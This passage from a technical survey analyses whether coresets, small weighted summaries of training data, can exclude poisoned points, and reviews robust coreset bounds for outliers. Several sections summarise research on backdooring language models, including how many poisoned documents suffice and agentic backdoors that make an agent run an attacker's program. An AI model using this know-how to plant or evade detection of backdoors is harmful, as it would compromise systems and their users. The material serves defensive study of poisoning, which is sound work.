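| EL2N error | The squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label | The largest errors |
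| Entropy | How evenly the model spreads its prediction over the classes, −Σ p ln p | The most uncertain predictions |
| k-centre coverage | The distance from each example to the nearest selected one | A set that makes the largest such distance small |

EL2N and entropy can rate the same example differently because only EL2N uses the label. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.80 whatever the label, but flipping the label from the first class to the third raises the squared EL2N error almost tenfold, from 0.14 to 1.34.

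The survey's definition of sensitivity is also much weaker than the theory's. It takes the maximum over the parameter settings at several stages of training, whereas the theory takes it over every possible setting. An example can therefore have a low sensitivity score even if it would dominate the total loss at other settings.

Without a guarantee, the case for these methods rests on experiments, and the results are mixed. The survey reproduces a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which a standard image network classified 95.6 per cent of images correctly when trained on all the data, and 36.7 per cent when trained on a random 1 per cent of it. Only three of the eleven selection methods beat random selection at that size. The best reached 42.8 per cent, while GraNd reached 26.7, GRAD-MATCH 30.8 and CRAIG 31.7. Some rankings reversed with larger subsets. At 30 per cent of the data, a bilevel method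 that had trailed random selection slightly outperformed it, by 90.9 to 90.2 per cent.

### Proofs for networks and language models

Some selection methods for networks come with proofs, but their guarantees fall well short of covering every candidate solution. Ozan Sener and Silvio Savarese proved an early result about k-centre coverage. If every training example is within a distance r of a selected one, and nearby examples have similar losses, the average loss on the full data cannot be much higher than on the subset. *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2024) points out that the proof also assumes zero training loss on the subset and labels drawn at random from a structured distribution. It adds that the usual greedy algorithm, like the one for the smallest enclosing ball, tends to select outliers.

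*SLAP* (2026) applies the covering argument to instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and answers. It again assumes that the loss changes only gradually from one example to another. Because the radius r is a maximum, leaving out one remote example makes the bound weak. A flipped label can break the assumption, since two almost identical inputs may then have very different losses.

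Axiotis and colleagues replaced coverage with sensitivity sampling. They convert each example into a vector with a cheap model and cluster the vectors by k-means. The expensive model then computes the loss at the k centres only. An example's chance of selection grows with the loss at its centre and with its distance from that centre. If losses within a cluster differ by at most λ times a power of the distance, about 1/ε² sampled examples estimate the total loss of the full dataset to within

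ε · (total loss + 2λ · clustering cost)

with constant probability. The weights are inverse probabilities, as in the clustering constructions, and this result has an explicit ε. But it concerns only the loss of the current model, which is a single candidate solution. Axiotis and colleagues argue that a sample with this property contains typical examples, so training on it should resemble training on the full data. They do not prove this last step.

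Some assumption of this kind is necessary because a single example may account for the whole loss, as in the earlier case of one point at 1 among many at 0. Any method would have to evaluate a constant fraction of the dataset to find that example reliably. Axiotis and colleagues checked their assumption on images of handwritten digits, where the required λ was 0.014 for 80 per cent of the examples and 0.059 for 99 per cent. The check leaves out the last 1 per cent, which could contain all the examples planted by an attacker.

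*Bound to Disagree* (2026) instead proves a bound on the model's error on new data. It treats any coreset selector followed by ordinary training as sample compression, because the selected examples are enough to reproduce the final model. The unselected examples can then be used to bound the error, with a correction because the selector had access to them. The bound holds even for heuristics that have no ε, but it does not compare the model with one trained on the full dataset.

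The uniform guarantee survives in one part of running language models, but not in training them. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, stores a key and a value for each earlier token and combines them whenever it processes a new one. *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention* (2026) studies small summaries of this store that are accurate for every query (a request for stored information) within a given range. Accuracy for queries fixed in advance would not be enough, because each new query depends on outputs the model computed from the summary. The smallest known summaries for all queries at once are larger than those for a single query by a factor that depends on the dimension of the keys. When the stored values are single numbers, it is unknown whether any such factor is necessary.

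## Whether a faithful summary can leave out poisoned points

A summary that meets the guarantee for every candidate solution has to approximate the cost of the whole dataset, including any points an attacker added. To filter out the poisoned points, it would also have to approximate the cost of the clean data alone. It can do both only if the poisoned points add little to the cost under every candidate.

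### The argument step by step

Let G be the clean data, P the poisoned points, and D the two together. Suppose S is an ε-coreset of D and also an ε-coreset of G. Then for every candidate solution c:

1. Costs add up over points, so f(D, c) = f(G, c) + f(P, c).
2. Because S is an ε-coreset of D, f(S, c) ≥ (1 − ε) · f(D, c).
3. Because S is an ε-coreset of G, f(S, c) ≤ (1 + ε) · f(G, c).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together mean that f(G, c) is at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) of f(D, c). The poisoned points account for the rest, so

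f(P, c) ≤ 2ε/(1 + ε) · f(D, c)

For ε = 0.1 the limit is 18 per cent of the total cost, and for ε = 0.01 it is 2 per cent. If the poisoned points' share of the cost exceeds the limit under even one candidate, no choice of points and weights can make a summary faithful to both datasets.

The limit is exact. If the poison stays within it everywhere, the clean data with every weight multiplied by 1 + ε is an ε-coreset of both D and G. A summary without the poison therefore exists in that case, but a builder can meet the guarantee without finding it, because the full dataset, poison included, is a valid coreset of itself.

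The same inequality shows what would have happened without any filtering. Let c_G be the best solution for the clean data and c_D the best for the tampered data. Then

f(G, c_D) ≤ f(D, c_D) ≤ f(D, c_G) ≤ (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · f(G, c_G)

The first inequality holds because losses are never negative, the second because c_D is the best solution on D, and the third by step 4. For ε = 0.1, training on all the data gives a loss on the clean data at most 22 per cent above the lowest possible. The best solution on S has the same bound, because S is an ε-coreset of G. So if safety is measured by loss on the clean data, the uniform guarantee can certify a filtered summary only where training on the unfiltered data was already about as safe.

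The bound changes a little if the attacker alters existing points, for instance by flipping labels. Let H be the dataset before the alterations. A summary can be faithful to both H and D only if, for every candidate, the losses on H and D are within a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) of each other. Training on D then gives a loss on H of at most the square of that factor times the optimum, or 1.49 times the optimum for ε = 0.1. Training on the summary still gives at most 1.22 times the optimum, so its guarantee is slightly better than that of the unfiltered data.

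### Planted points at 3 and at 100

The test dataset is far outside the limit. Its poison share depends on where the centre is:

| Centre | Clean cost | Poison cost | Poison's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 20,000 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 490 | 19,208 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 9,898 | 16,200 | 62% |
| 50 | 245,098 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 100 | 980,098 | 0 | 0% |

The share is above 18 per cent for every centre between about −43 and 23. A summary could be faithful to both the clean and the tampered data only if ε were about 0.99, which is hardly a guarantee.

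Reweighting the clean points does not help. At c = 0, the points at −1 and +1 each have a loss of 1, so a summary made only of these points has a total loss equal to its total weight. With ε = 0.1, that weight would have to be at least 18,088 to bring the summary within 10% of the true total loss at c = 0. But the summary must also be within 10% for very distant centres, which limits its total weight to 110.

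Suppose the attacker plants the two points at 3 instead. Their share of the cost is largest when the centre is at about −0.33, where it reaches 17 per cent. That is just inside the limit, so a clean-only summary exists, with weight 53.9 on each of the two clean locations. But the two points at 3 move the mean of the full dataset only to 0.06, which raises the clean cost by 0.36 per cent. To stay within the limit, the two points can be at most 3.14 from the clean mean, so no pair that a faithful summary could leave out would raise the clean cost by more than about 0.4 per cent.

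This damage is much smaller than the 22 per cent the general bound allows. Near a smooth minimum, a small shift in the solution raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. Doubling the number of points at 3 from two to four would raise the clean loss by 1.4 per cent, almost four times as much. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that clean loss generally rises with the square of a small poison rate when the losses are smooth and the clean optimum is well defined. In the paper's experiments with language models, however, the damage followed a non-integer power of the poison rate, so the quadratic rule may not carry over.

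With two centres, even the planted points at 3 exceed the limit. Centres at −1 and +1 fit the clean data perfectly, so any loss on the planted points is the total loss. Similarly, if a neural network fits its clean training examples almost perfectly but has a noticeable loss on the poisoned ones, the poisoned examples account for almost all of the total loss. A summary that is accurate for those parameters has to represent them.

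### What the poison does to the error allowance

The single-optimum guarantee is easier to meet without the planted points. A summary containing only the two clean locations, with weight 49 each, has its best centre at 0. On the tampered data, the objective value at this centre is 2 per cent above the minimum, so the summary passes at ε = 0.1 and, in this example, leaves out the poison as a defender would want.

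But much worse summaries pass the same test. One of them puts weight 47 on each clean location and weight 6 on the point at 100, which is three times the poison's weight in the data. The best centre for this summary is 6, where the sum of squared distances over the tampered data is 8 per cent above its minimum. Over the clean points alone, the sum is 3,626, or 37 times its minimum. Training on the full tampered dataset would have given a sum of only 490 for the clean points.

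Both summaries pass because the guarantee allows error in proportion to the loss on the tampered data. The planted points raise that loss so much that a 10% error is about 1,970 at the minimum. That is twenty times the minimum loss on the clean points, 98, which is the loss that matters to the defender.

The uniform guarantee has the same weakness. A summary with weight 98 on the point 0 and weight 2 on the point 100 has a cost exactly 98 too low at every centre, an error of at most 0.5 per cent. It is an excellent coreset for one centre, even though it replaces the two clean groups with a single point. Without the poison, the same simplification would violate the guarantee, because with the centre at 0 the summary would have zero cost while the clean data have a cost of 98.

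Removing the poison from a summary may not undo its effect. The valid summary described earlier, with weight 98 on +1 and weight 2 on 100, omits all 49 points at −1. If an analyst recognises the point at 100 as suspicious and deletes it, the best remaining centre is +1, which doubles the clean cost. Deleting the same points from the original data would have put the centre at 0. The poison had increased the error that the guarantee allowed, so the summary could omit the clean points at −1, and deleting the poison afterwards does not restore them.

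### Leaving out the points but keeping their effect

A summary can contain no poisoned points and still have the full effect of the attack. The single point at 2 with weight 100 gives the exact one-centre cost once a constant is added. It is not one of the planted points, but it puts the centre exactly where the attacker moved it. Any method designed to match the mean of the data has this problem. Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* that one adversarial point can move the mean arbitrarily far.

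Merging points can also preserve the poison's effect in a summary that contains only clean points. Suppose the attacker plants 20 extra copies of +1 among the 98 clean points. A summary may discard every planted copy and keep one clean copy of +1 with a weight of 69. The best centre is then 0.17, the same as for the full tampered data. An audit that traced the origin of each kept point would find no planted ones.

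A summary can also include a poisoned point but give it almost no influence. If the test dataset's summary kept the point at 100 with a weight of 0.02 and gave the clean locations their usual weights, the best centre would be about 0.02. A defender therefore has to check the weights as well as which points the summary includes.

Importance sampling does not reduce the poison's weight on average. With m draws, selection probabilities p(x) and weights of 1/(m · p(x)), as before, the expected total weight of the poisoned points is

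m · Σ p(x) · 1/(m · p(x)) = |P|, summing over the points x in P

The selection probabilities cancel, as they did for the cost, so the expected total weight of the poisoned points equals their original number, which is 2 in the test dataset. This holds for both uniform and sensitivity sampling, provided every poisoned point has some chance of selection.

Individual samples can differ greatly from this average. Ten uniform draws from the test dataset, each with weight 10, miss both planted points 82 per cent of the time. When exactly one draw is a planted point, the total planted weight is 10 instead of 2, and the best centre is at about 10, where the clean cost is 101 times its minimum. Sampling by sensitivity makes such large differences rarer because it is more likely to include the poison. Each planted point has a sensitivity of almost one half, so ten such draws miss both only 0.1 per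 cent of the time.

### Harm that the clean cost does not measure

The argument so far has been about an attack's effect on the total cost of the clean data. Many attackers do not care about that total. A targeted attack needs to change the model's answer for only one input, and a backdoor only for inputs that contain its trigger. The clean data may include few or no such inputs, so the attack can succeed completely while that total hardly changes.

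A model with two adjustable numbers shows how. It predicts c for ordinary inputs and b for inputs with a trigger. There are a million clean examples, none with the trigger, and their values have a variance of 1. The attacker adds 250 examples that contain the trigger and have the value 1. The cost is

f(D, (c, b)) = Σ (x − c)² + 250 · (1 − b)²

where the sum runs over the clean examples. Suppose b can be anything from 0, which is harmless, to 1, which is what the attacker wants. The poisoned examples then cost at most 250, while the clean ones cost at least a million, so the poison's share never exceeds 0.025 per cent. But the best value of b is 1, and choosing it does not change the clean cost at all. The bound from the earlier argument holds perfectly, and so does the backdoor.

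An ε-coreset with ε = 0.1 can drop all 250 poisoned examples, keep all of them, or give them 400 times their original weight, and still be valid. If b could take any value, the poisoned examples would dominate the cost at extreme settings, and the summary would have to represent them. The guarantee can therefore require a summary to represent this kind of poisoned example, but it can never require the summary to exclude them.

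The model also suggests why the size of the clean dataset might not matter. Suppose the cost includes a penalty of 100b², which favours the harmless setting. If the poisoned examples have total weight m, the best b is m/(m + 100). For m = 250 this is about 0.71, whether the attacker hides the examples among a million clean ones or a billion. This result assumes that the penalty stays fixed as the data grow and that the trigger has its own parameter, which it doesn't in a real network.

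*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a more realistic case that can still be solved exactly. Each of the two classes of clean data forms a bell-shaped cloud. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points a distance α in a chosen direction, and gives them the other class's label. The attack changes clean accuracy only in proportion to π², so a small amount of poison is nearly invisible in ordinary tests.

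Whether the backdoor works depends on what the classifier can learn. For a linear classifier, success depends on πα², and the poison's contribution to the sum of squared distances is proportional to the same quantity. A rarer poison therefore needs a larger shift α but contributes the same amount to the sum. If the classifier has a squared feature aligned with the trigger, the backdoor needs only a fixed πα⁴, so the necessary α grows more slowly as π falls and the poison's contribution shrinks towards zero.

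The difference is large when poison is rare. If a clean classifier is right 93 per cent of the time and the attacker wants 90 per cent success, the limiting formulas give the following approximate values, with α in units of the noise in the trigger's direction:

| Poisoned fraction of the class (π) | α, linear | α, learned feature | πα², linear | πα², learned feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 | 6.3 | 0.35 |
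| 0.01% | 251 | 19 | 6.3 | 0.035 |

As the attack becomes rarer, a distance-based coreset can thus need to represent the poison less and less, even though the attack works just as well. The analysis assumes that the feature already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the direction as well, its overlap with the trigger was 60 to 95 per cent of the maximum, so the assumption favours the attacker, but not greatly.

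### How many poisoned examples are enough

Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a successful attack at every model size they tested. They counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model's text is, by 50. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

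The pattern held in other settings. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poison rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

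For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens. Even if each had ten times the loss of an ordinary token, the poison would account for about 0.0016 per cent of the total loss, far below the 18 per cent limit for ε = 0.1. At a model with those losses, a summary could drop the documents or multiply their weight several thousand times and stay within the permitted error.

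Later work supports the idea that the count matters more than the share, but the count itself varies widely with the behaviour and the method:

- *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in fine-tuning, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.
- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) puts the point of roughly 50 per cent attack success at 19 examples, for a small add-on to a model. Accuracy on clean data stayed essentially the same.
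- *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that planted hidden tool calls in an agent, a model that can act through other software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up 49 per cent of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000.

Harder behaviours may need far more poisoned documents in pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then gave them ordinary clean post-training. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked. With 2,500, it worked on the largest model at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4 per cent of prompts.

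About 500,000 documents, or 0.1 per cent of the training text, raised this figure to 92.7 per cent when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. The figure was 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. These experiments don't show that a constant number of documents is enough for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent for the three model sizes, in order. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

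Anthropic cautions that the original result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any material into the training data, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

### The chance of dropping them all

If a builder keeps each document independently with probability q, the chance of accidentally dropping all 250 poisoned documents is (1 − q)^250.

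| Share of data kept | Expected poisoned documents left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 10% | 25 | About 4 in a trillion |
| 50% | 125 | About 1 in 10^75 |

An even chance of excluding all the poisoned documents would require discarding about 99.7 per cent of the dataset. Selecting documents by loss may make exclusion less likely. If random tokens make the poisoned documents ten times as likely to be kept as the average document, keeping 1 per cent of the data gives the same odds of excluding them all as the 10 per cent row.

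A defender may not need to exclude every poisoned document, however. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were too few. A random tenth of the data would contain about 25 of the 250, so training on it would probably have stopped the attack, if each kept document counted only once. But the defender would also lose nine tenths of the clean data, and an attacker who expected the reduction could plant 2,500 documents instead.

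Getting that many documents into the data would be harder but might still be possible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13 per cent of comments posted on web pages would make it through collection and filtering into a training dataset. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, or on about 1.9 million pages for 250 to remain after a random 90 per cent reduction.

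Weighting restores much of the influence that poisoned documents lose when a summary keeps fewer of them. If the summary keeps 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, each with weight 10, their total weight is still 250. In the two-number model, b stays at 0.71, whereas 25 unweighted examples would lower it to 0.2. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, though they did not test weighted coresets. If so, one update with ten times the weight may do less in real training than ten separate updates.

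The effect of any poisoned points left in the summary also depends on which clean examples remain. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model that was instructed to answer in German. Each request for a list included the name Michael, and none of the lists contained any German. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from the same model without the German instruction, it answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael, but not to prompts with other names.

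They found the same pattern in image classification. The poison consisted of 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The resulting classifier misclassified 9.8 per cent of other digits with the patch as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, also from 0 to 4, raised that figure to 60.5 per cent.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the trigger and the task always occur together, so training can attribute the unwanted behaviour to the task. Clean examples contain the same task without the unwanted behaviour, so training attributes the behaviour to the trigger instead. Clean data therefore strengthen the attack here, whereas they had no effect on b in the two-number model. A summary that keeps a fixed set of poisoned examples could become more or less dangerous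 depending on which clean examples it also keeps, and testing the suspicious examples alone would not reveal this.

### Harmful text as ordinary data

Poison that is openly harmful is no easier for a coreset to exclude. A language model's training loss measures how well it predicts the next token, and clear instructions for making a weapon may be as predictable as clear instructions for repairing a bicycle. Suppose harmful documents make up 2 per cent of a corpus and, for a given model, have the same average loss per token as the rest. A summary with ε = 0.1 could omit them or give them up to six times their original weight and still meet the guarantee for that model. If they made up 30 per cent, the summary would have to represent them or give other documents enough extra weight to replace their share of the loss.

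Poisoned documents can also look ordinary. One of the documents Hu and colleagues planted reads like a programmer's note about a routine repair. Their poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, with average scores of 58.5 and 58.3 per cent for the largest size after pretraining. Low quality is not a reliable sign of poison either, since *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that injected comments did not affect the quality a filter assigned to the surrounding documents.

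Clustering may even protect rare harmful material from removal. If someone converts documents into vectors and builds a k-means coreset from them, a small group of similar documents about weapons can form its own cluster. The coreset may then have to represent that cluster, just as it would a small cluster of documents about a rare disease.

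## Coresets made for data with outliers

An ordinary coreset has to represent a poisoned point with a large loss, because that loss is part of the total. Researchers who study data with outliers therefore leave out the points with the largest losses for each candidate solution, and look for a small summary that reproduces the total loss of the remaining points.

### The trimmed cost

The trimmed cost f_b(D, c) is the cost that remains after removing the b points of D with the largest losses at c. The number b is the removal budget. For the test dataset with one centre, the trimmed costs are:

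| Budget b | Trimmed cost at c = 0 | Best centre | Lowest trimmed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,098 | 2 | 19,698 |
| 1 | 10,098 | 1.01 | 9,997 |
| 2 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 3 | 97 | 0.01 or −0.01 | 97 |

With an outlier budget of 2, the best single centre is again the mean of the clean points. The best pair of centres is again −1 and +1, with zero clustering error.

Which points are removed depends on the centre, so the analyst has to specify how many outliers there may be, but not which points they are. At c = 100 the planted points have no loss, so a budget of 2 removes two clean points at −1 instead. The trimmed cost is still 959,696, so a solver that minimises it will not return that centre.

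The points of a summary have weights, so on a summary the budget counts weight. Removing 2 units may mean removing one point of weight 2, or part of a heavier point. A weighted subset S is a robust coreset if

|f_b(S, c) − f_b(D, c)| ≤ ε · f_b(D, c) for every candidate solution c and every b from 0 to m

Huang and colleagues use this definition in *Near-Tight Robust Coresets for Clustering in Euclidean Spaces* and include fractional budgets such as 1.5. When b = 0, the definition reduces to the ordinary guarantee, so every robust coreset is also an ε-coreset.

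Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Near-optimal Coresets for Robust Clustering* that covering every outlier budget makes the summaries composable. Suppose two machines each summarise half of a dataset that may contain two outliers. One machine may hold both outliers, or each may hold one, and the split can change with the candidate centre. A summary accurate only for a budget of two would not work for a machine with one outlier.

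### A summary that keeps the suspects

A robust coreset keeps the planted points, with accurate weights, so that a solver can discard them later. For the test dataset with m = 2, the three-point summary (−1 with weight 49, +1 with weight 49, 100 with weight 2) is exact for every budget. A solver that removes 2 units of weight finds the centre 0.

A robust coreset has to weight the suspect points much more accurately than an ordinary coreset does. If the summary gives the point at 100 a weight of 2.2 instead of 2, it is still a valid ordinary coreset at ε = 0.1, because the extra weight adds at most 10 per cent to the cost at any centre. But after a solver removes 2 units of weight, 0.2 units remain at 100, and the trimmed cost at c = 0 is 2,098 instead of 98, which is 21 times too high. A robust coreset with ε = 0.1 has to give the point at 100 a weight between about 1.998 and 2.002. The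 upper limit comes from b = 2 and the lower one from fractional budgets just below 2. If the weight were 1.9, a budget of 1.9 would remove the point at 100 from the summary, and the summary's trimmed cost at c = 0 would be 98, while the true value is 1,098.

The summary must also represent the clean points more accurately. With a budget of 2, the earlier summary with weight 98 on +1 and weight 2 on 100 has a trimmed cost of zero at c = 1, while the true value is 196. The poison had increased the error that the guarantee allowed, and trimming removes that increase.

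Sampling by sensitivity does not work directly on data with outliers. *Layered Sampling for Robust Optimization Problems* (2020) explains that a point may be an outlier for one solution and not for another, which makes its sensitivity hard to compute. The amount of outlier weight in a random sample also varies, so it is unclear how much weight to remove from the sample.

### Why about m points are unavoidable

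Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that some datasets need a robust coreset with on the order of m points, even on a line with one centre. Their example uses unsquared distances and m + 1 points, at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m. With a budget of m, only one point survives the trimming, so the trimmed cost is the distance from the centre to the nearest data point. The proof has three steps:

1. Put the centre very far away. All distances are then nearly equal, so the summary's total weight must exceed m by at least 1 − ε. Otherwise too little weight would survive the trimming.
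2. Put the centre midway between two neighbouring points. The true trimmed cost is 0.5. If the summary contains neither neighbour, all its points are at least 1.5 away, and its trimmed cost is at least 1.5 · (1 − ε).
3. For any ε below 0.5, that is more than the permitted (1 + ε) · 0.5. The summary must therefore contain at least one of every two neighbours, or about m/2 points in all.

In this example, every point but one is an outlier. But a coreset whose guarantee covers every budget can need about m points even if outliers are rare. Suppose the attacker moves one of the two planted points from 100 to 100,000. At c = 0, the trimmed cost is about 10 billion for b = 0, 10,098 for b = 1 and 98 for b = 2. The point at 100,000 contributes nearly all of the first value, the point at 100 nearly all of the second, and the clean points all of the third.

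A summary without the point at 100 could still match the cost at b = 1 by giving the point at 100,000 a weight of 1.000001. The 0.000001 left after trimming would contribute the missing 10,000. But at b = 1.5, the true trimmed cost is 5,098, and the summary's is about 98. With m planted points, each far enough beyond the last, the summary has to keep them all.

### From exponential size to a settled answer

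Dan Feldman and Leonard Schulman published the first coreset construction for data with outliers in 2012. The coreset's size contains the factor (k + m)^(k + m), where k is the number of centres and m is the number of outliers. For 10 centres and 100 outliers, this factor is about 10^224. A later construction avoided the factor by relaxing the guarantee, so that the number of points removed from the summary could differ somewhat from the number removed from the data.

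Huang, Jiang and colleagues achieved the strict guarantee with O(m) points plus a number that depends only on k and ε. For k-median, which adds up unsquared distances, that number is about k³/ε⁵. Their construction works as follows:

1. Find a rough solution and put its farthest points, on the order of m of them, into the coreset with weight 1 each.
2. Divide the rest of each cluster into rings around its rough centre, each twice as wide as the one inside it.
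3. Draw a uniform sample from each of a limited number of rings. The sample has to be accurate for any number of removals, because the number of outliers in a ring depends on the candidate centres.
4. Merge the other rings into groups with very little cost, and replace each group with its nearest and farthest points. Choose their weights so that the group's size and its cost at the rough centre stay the same. For points at distances 1, 2 and 3, for example, the points at 1 and 3 get weight 1.5 each.

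The difficult case is a group that trimming removes only partly, because the two substitute points may then represent the remaining points inaccurately. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this can happen to at most two groups in each cluster, apart from a limited number of groups whose distances are similar to those of a candidate centre. The groups contribute so little to the clustering cost that the resulting error is acceptable.

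Jiang and Lou (2025), in *Coresets for Robust Clustering via Black-box Reductions to Vanilla Case*, identified density as one condition under which an ordinary coreset is already robust. Data are dense if every point belongs to a tight clump of at least about m/ε points. If one point in a clump has a high cost, so do its neighbours, which means that any m points account for only a small share of the total cost. Trimming them hardly changes the cost, so an ordinary coreset remains accurate.

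Because most datasets are not dense everywhere, Jiang and Lou store three kinds of points individually: the outliers of a rough solution, other points unusually far from its centres, and the points in small clusters. These total about km/ε points, and an ordinary coreset represents the rest. For k-median, a second method adds about m/ε² points, which is fewer than km/ε when there are many centres.

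A similar bound holds outside clustering. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work showing that if the total sensitivity is at most T for every subset of the data, a robust coreset needs about Tm/ε points on top of an ordinary coreset. T is 2 for k-means with one centre, but it is close to 100 for the classifier with 100 points on a circle, so the bound is useless there.

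*Towards Tight Robust Coresets for k-Medians Clustering* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the extra points for k-median to about m/ε. The sharpest proofs for ordinary coresets rely on finite nets of candidates, which are difficult to use here because moving the centres slightly can change which points are outliers. On the test dataset with a budget of 51, moving the centre from −0.01 to +0.01 changes the removed points from all 49 at +1 to all 49 at −1. The 2025 paper overcame this difficulty well enough to need only O(m) extra points in spaces of fixed dimension, but left open whether the same is possible in Euclidean space of any dimension.

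That result suggested a conjecture: the best size is m plus the ordinary coreset size. Huang, Li and Wu disproved it in *Near-Tight Robust Coresets for Clustering in Euclidean Spaces* and determined the best possible size up to logarithmic factors. For k-means it is of the order of

m + min(k/ε⁴, k^1.5/ε² + k√m/ε)

The conjecture does not include the term k√m/ε. For one centre, this makes no difference because √m/ε is never more than the larger of m and 1/ε². In general, ignoring constants and logarithms, the conjecture is too low by a factor of at most about k^(1/4), which is 10 for ten thousand centres.

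The next table compares the bounds for k-median with 10 centres, 1,000 outliers and ε = 0.1, without constants and logarithmic factors. N is the ordinary coreset size, about 2,200 here.

| Year | Order of size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | At least (k + m)^(k + m) | More than 10^3,000 |
| 2022 | m + k³/ε⁵ | 100 million |
| 2025, by reduction | N + min(km/ε, m/ε²) | 100,000 |
| 2025, direct | N + m/ε | 12,000 |
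| 2026, best possible | m + min(k/ε³, k^(4/3)/ε² + k · m^(1/3)/ε^(4/3)) | 5,300 |

### Outer, main and inner groups

The construction that achieves the 2026 bound starts from a rough solution with at most 2k centres. Let Φ be its trimmed cost at budget m, so that Φ/m is the trimmed cost divided by the number of outliers. For k-means, the construction sorts points by their distance from the nearest rough centre:

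- The outer group contains the m farthest points and any others whose squared distance is more than Φ/m. There can be at most m of those others, because their losses add up to no more than Φ. The coreset keeps the whole group, at most 2m points.
- The inner group contains points closer than ε times the outer distance. Any m of them together cost at most ε²Φ at the rough centres, so it matters little which ones the trimming removes. A summary of ordinary size is enough.
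- The main group contains everything in between.

If the rough centre for the test dataset is at 0, then Φ is 98 and Φ/m is 49. With ε = 0.1, the outer group begins at a distance of 7 and the inner group ends at 0.7. The two planted points are in the outer group and all the clean points are in the main group.

The extra term comes from the main group. The construction divides this group into rings, and each ring into clusters of similar size. Trimming can remove most of a small cluster, and a sample of that cluster may then misrepresent the few points left. The construction therefore chooses a threshold t and keeps all the points in every cluster of at most 2m/t points, which adds about km/t points to the coreset. Each remaining cluster has more than 2m/t points, so removing m points can take away half the weight of fewer than t of them. Sampling accurately enough to handle those clusters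 requires about kt/ε² points. A larger t reduces the number of points kept in the first step but increases the number sampled in the second. The two numbers are equal at t = ε√m, where each is about k√m/ε.

The matching lower bound uses a dataset with many small cells arranged in a grid. If a summary contains too few points from a cell, a suitable extra centre near that cell reveals the error. Without trimming, the grid cannot be much larger than k by k, because the distant cells add so much to the clustering objective that errors in only a few cells are small by comparison. Trimming removes most of the distant points that the extra centres do not affect, which makes the errors in the chosen cells large relative to the total. The grid can therefore be larger, and the summary has to cover more cells.

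### Fixing the number of outliers in advance

Some datasets have so many outliers that even a summary of m points is large. Fang, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Coreset for Robust Geometric Median*, cite a dataset of 5,473 page elements, about a tenth of which are outliers. They show that the size of a coreset for the geometric median, the single centre with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the points, need not depend on m if the dataset has at least 4m points. In d dimensions, the size is of the order of min(1/ε², d)/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

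Their guarantee does not contradict the argument from the points at 100 and 100,000, because it covers only one budget, fixed in advance. If at most a quarter of the points are outliers, most of the data remain after trimming wherever the centre is, and the trimmed cost cannot become very small. An error in representing the outliers is then a small share of that cost. Earlier proofs matched the number of outliers in each part of the dataset separately, whereas Fang and colleagues let errors in different parts cancel.

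Some condition of this kind is necessary, because a coreset for n points with m outliers may need on the order of m/(n − m) points, which becomes large when nearly all the points are outliers. On a line, the best possible size is 1/√ε + (m/n)/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, the two terms are 10 and 100 · m/n, so outliers start to affect the size noticeably once they make up about a tenth of the data.

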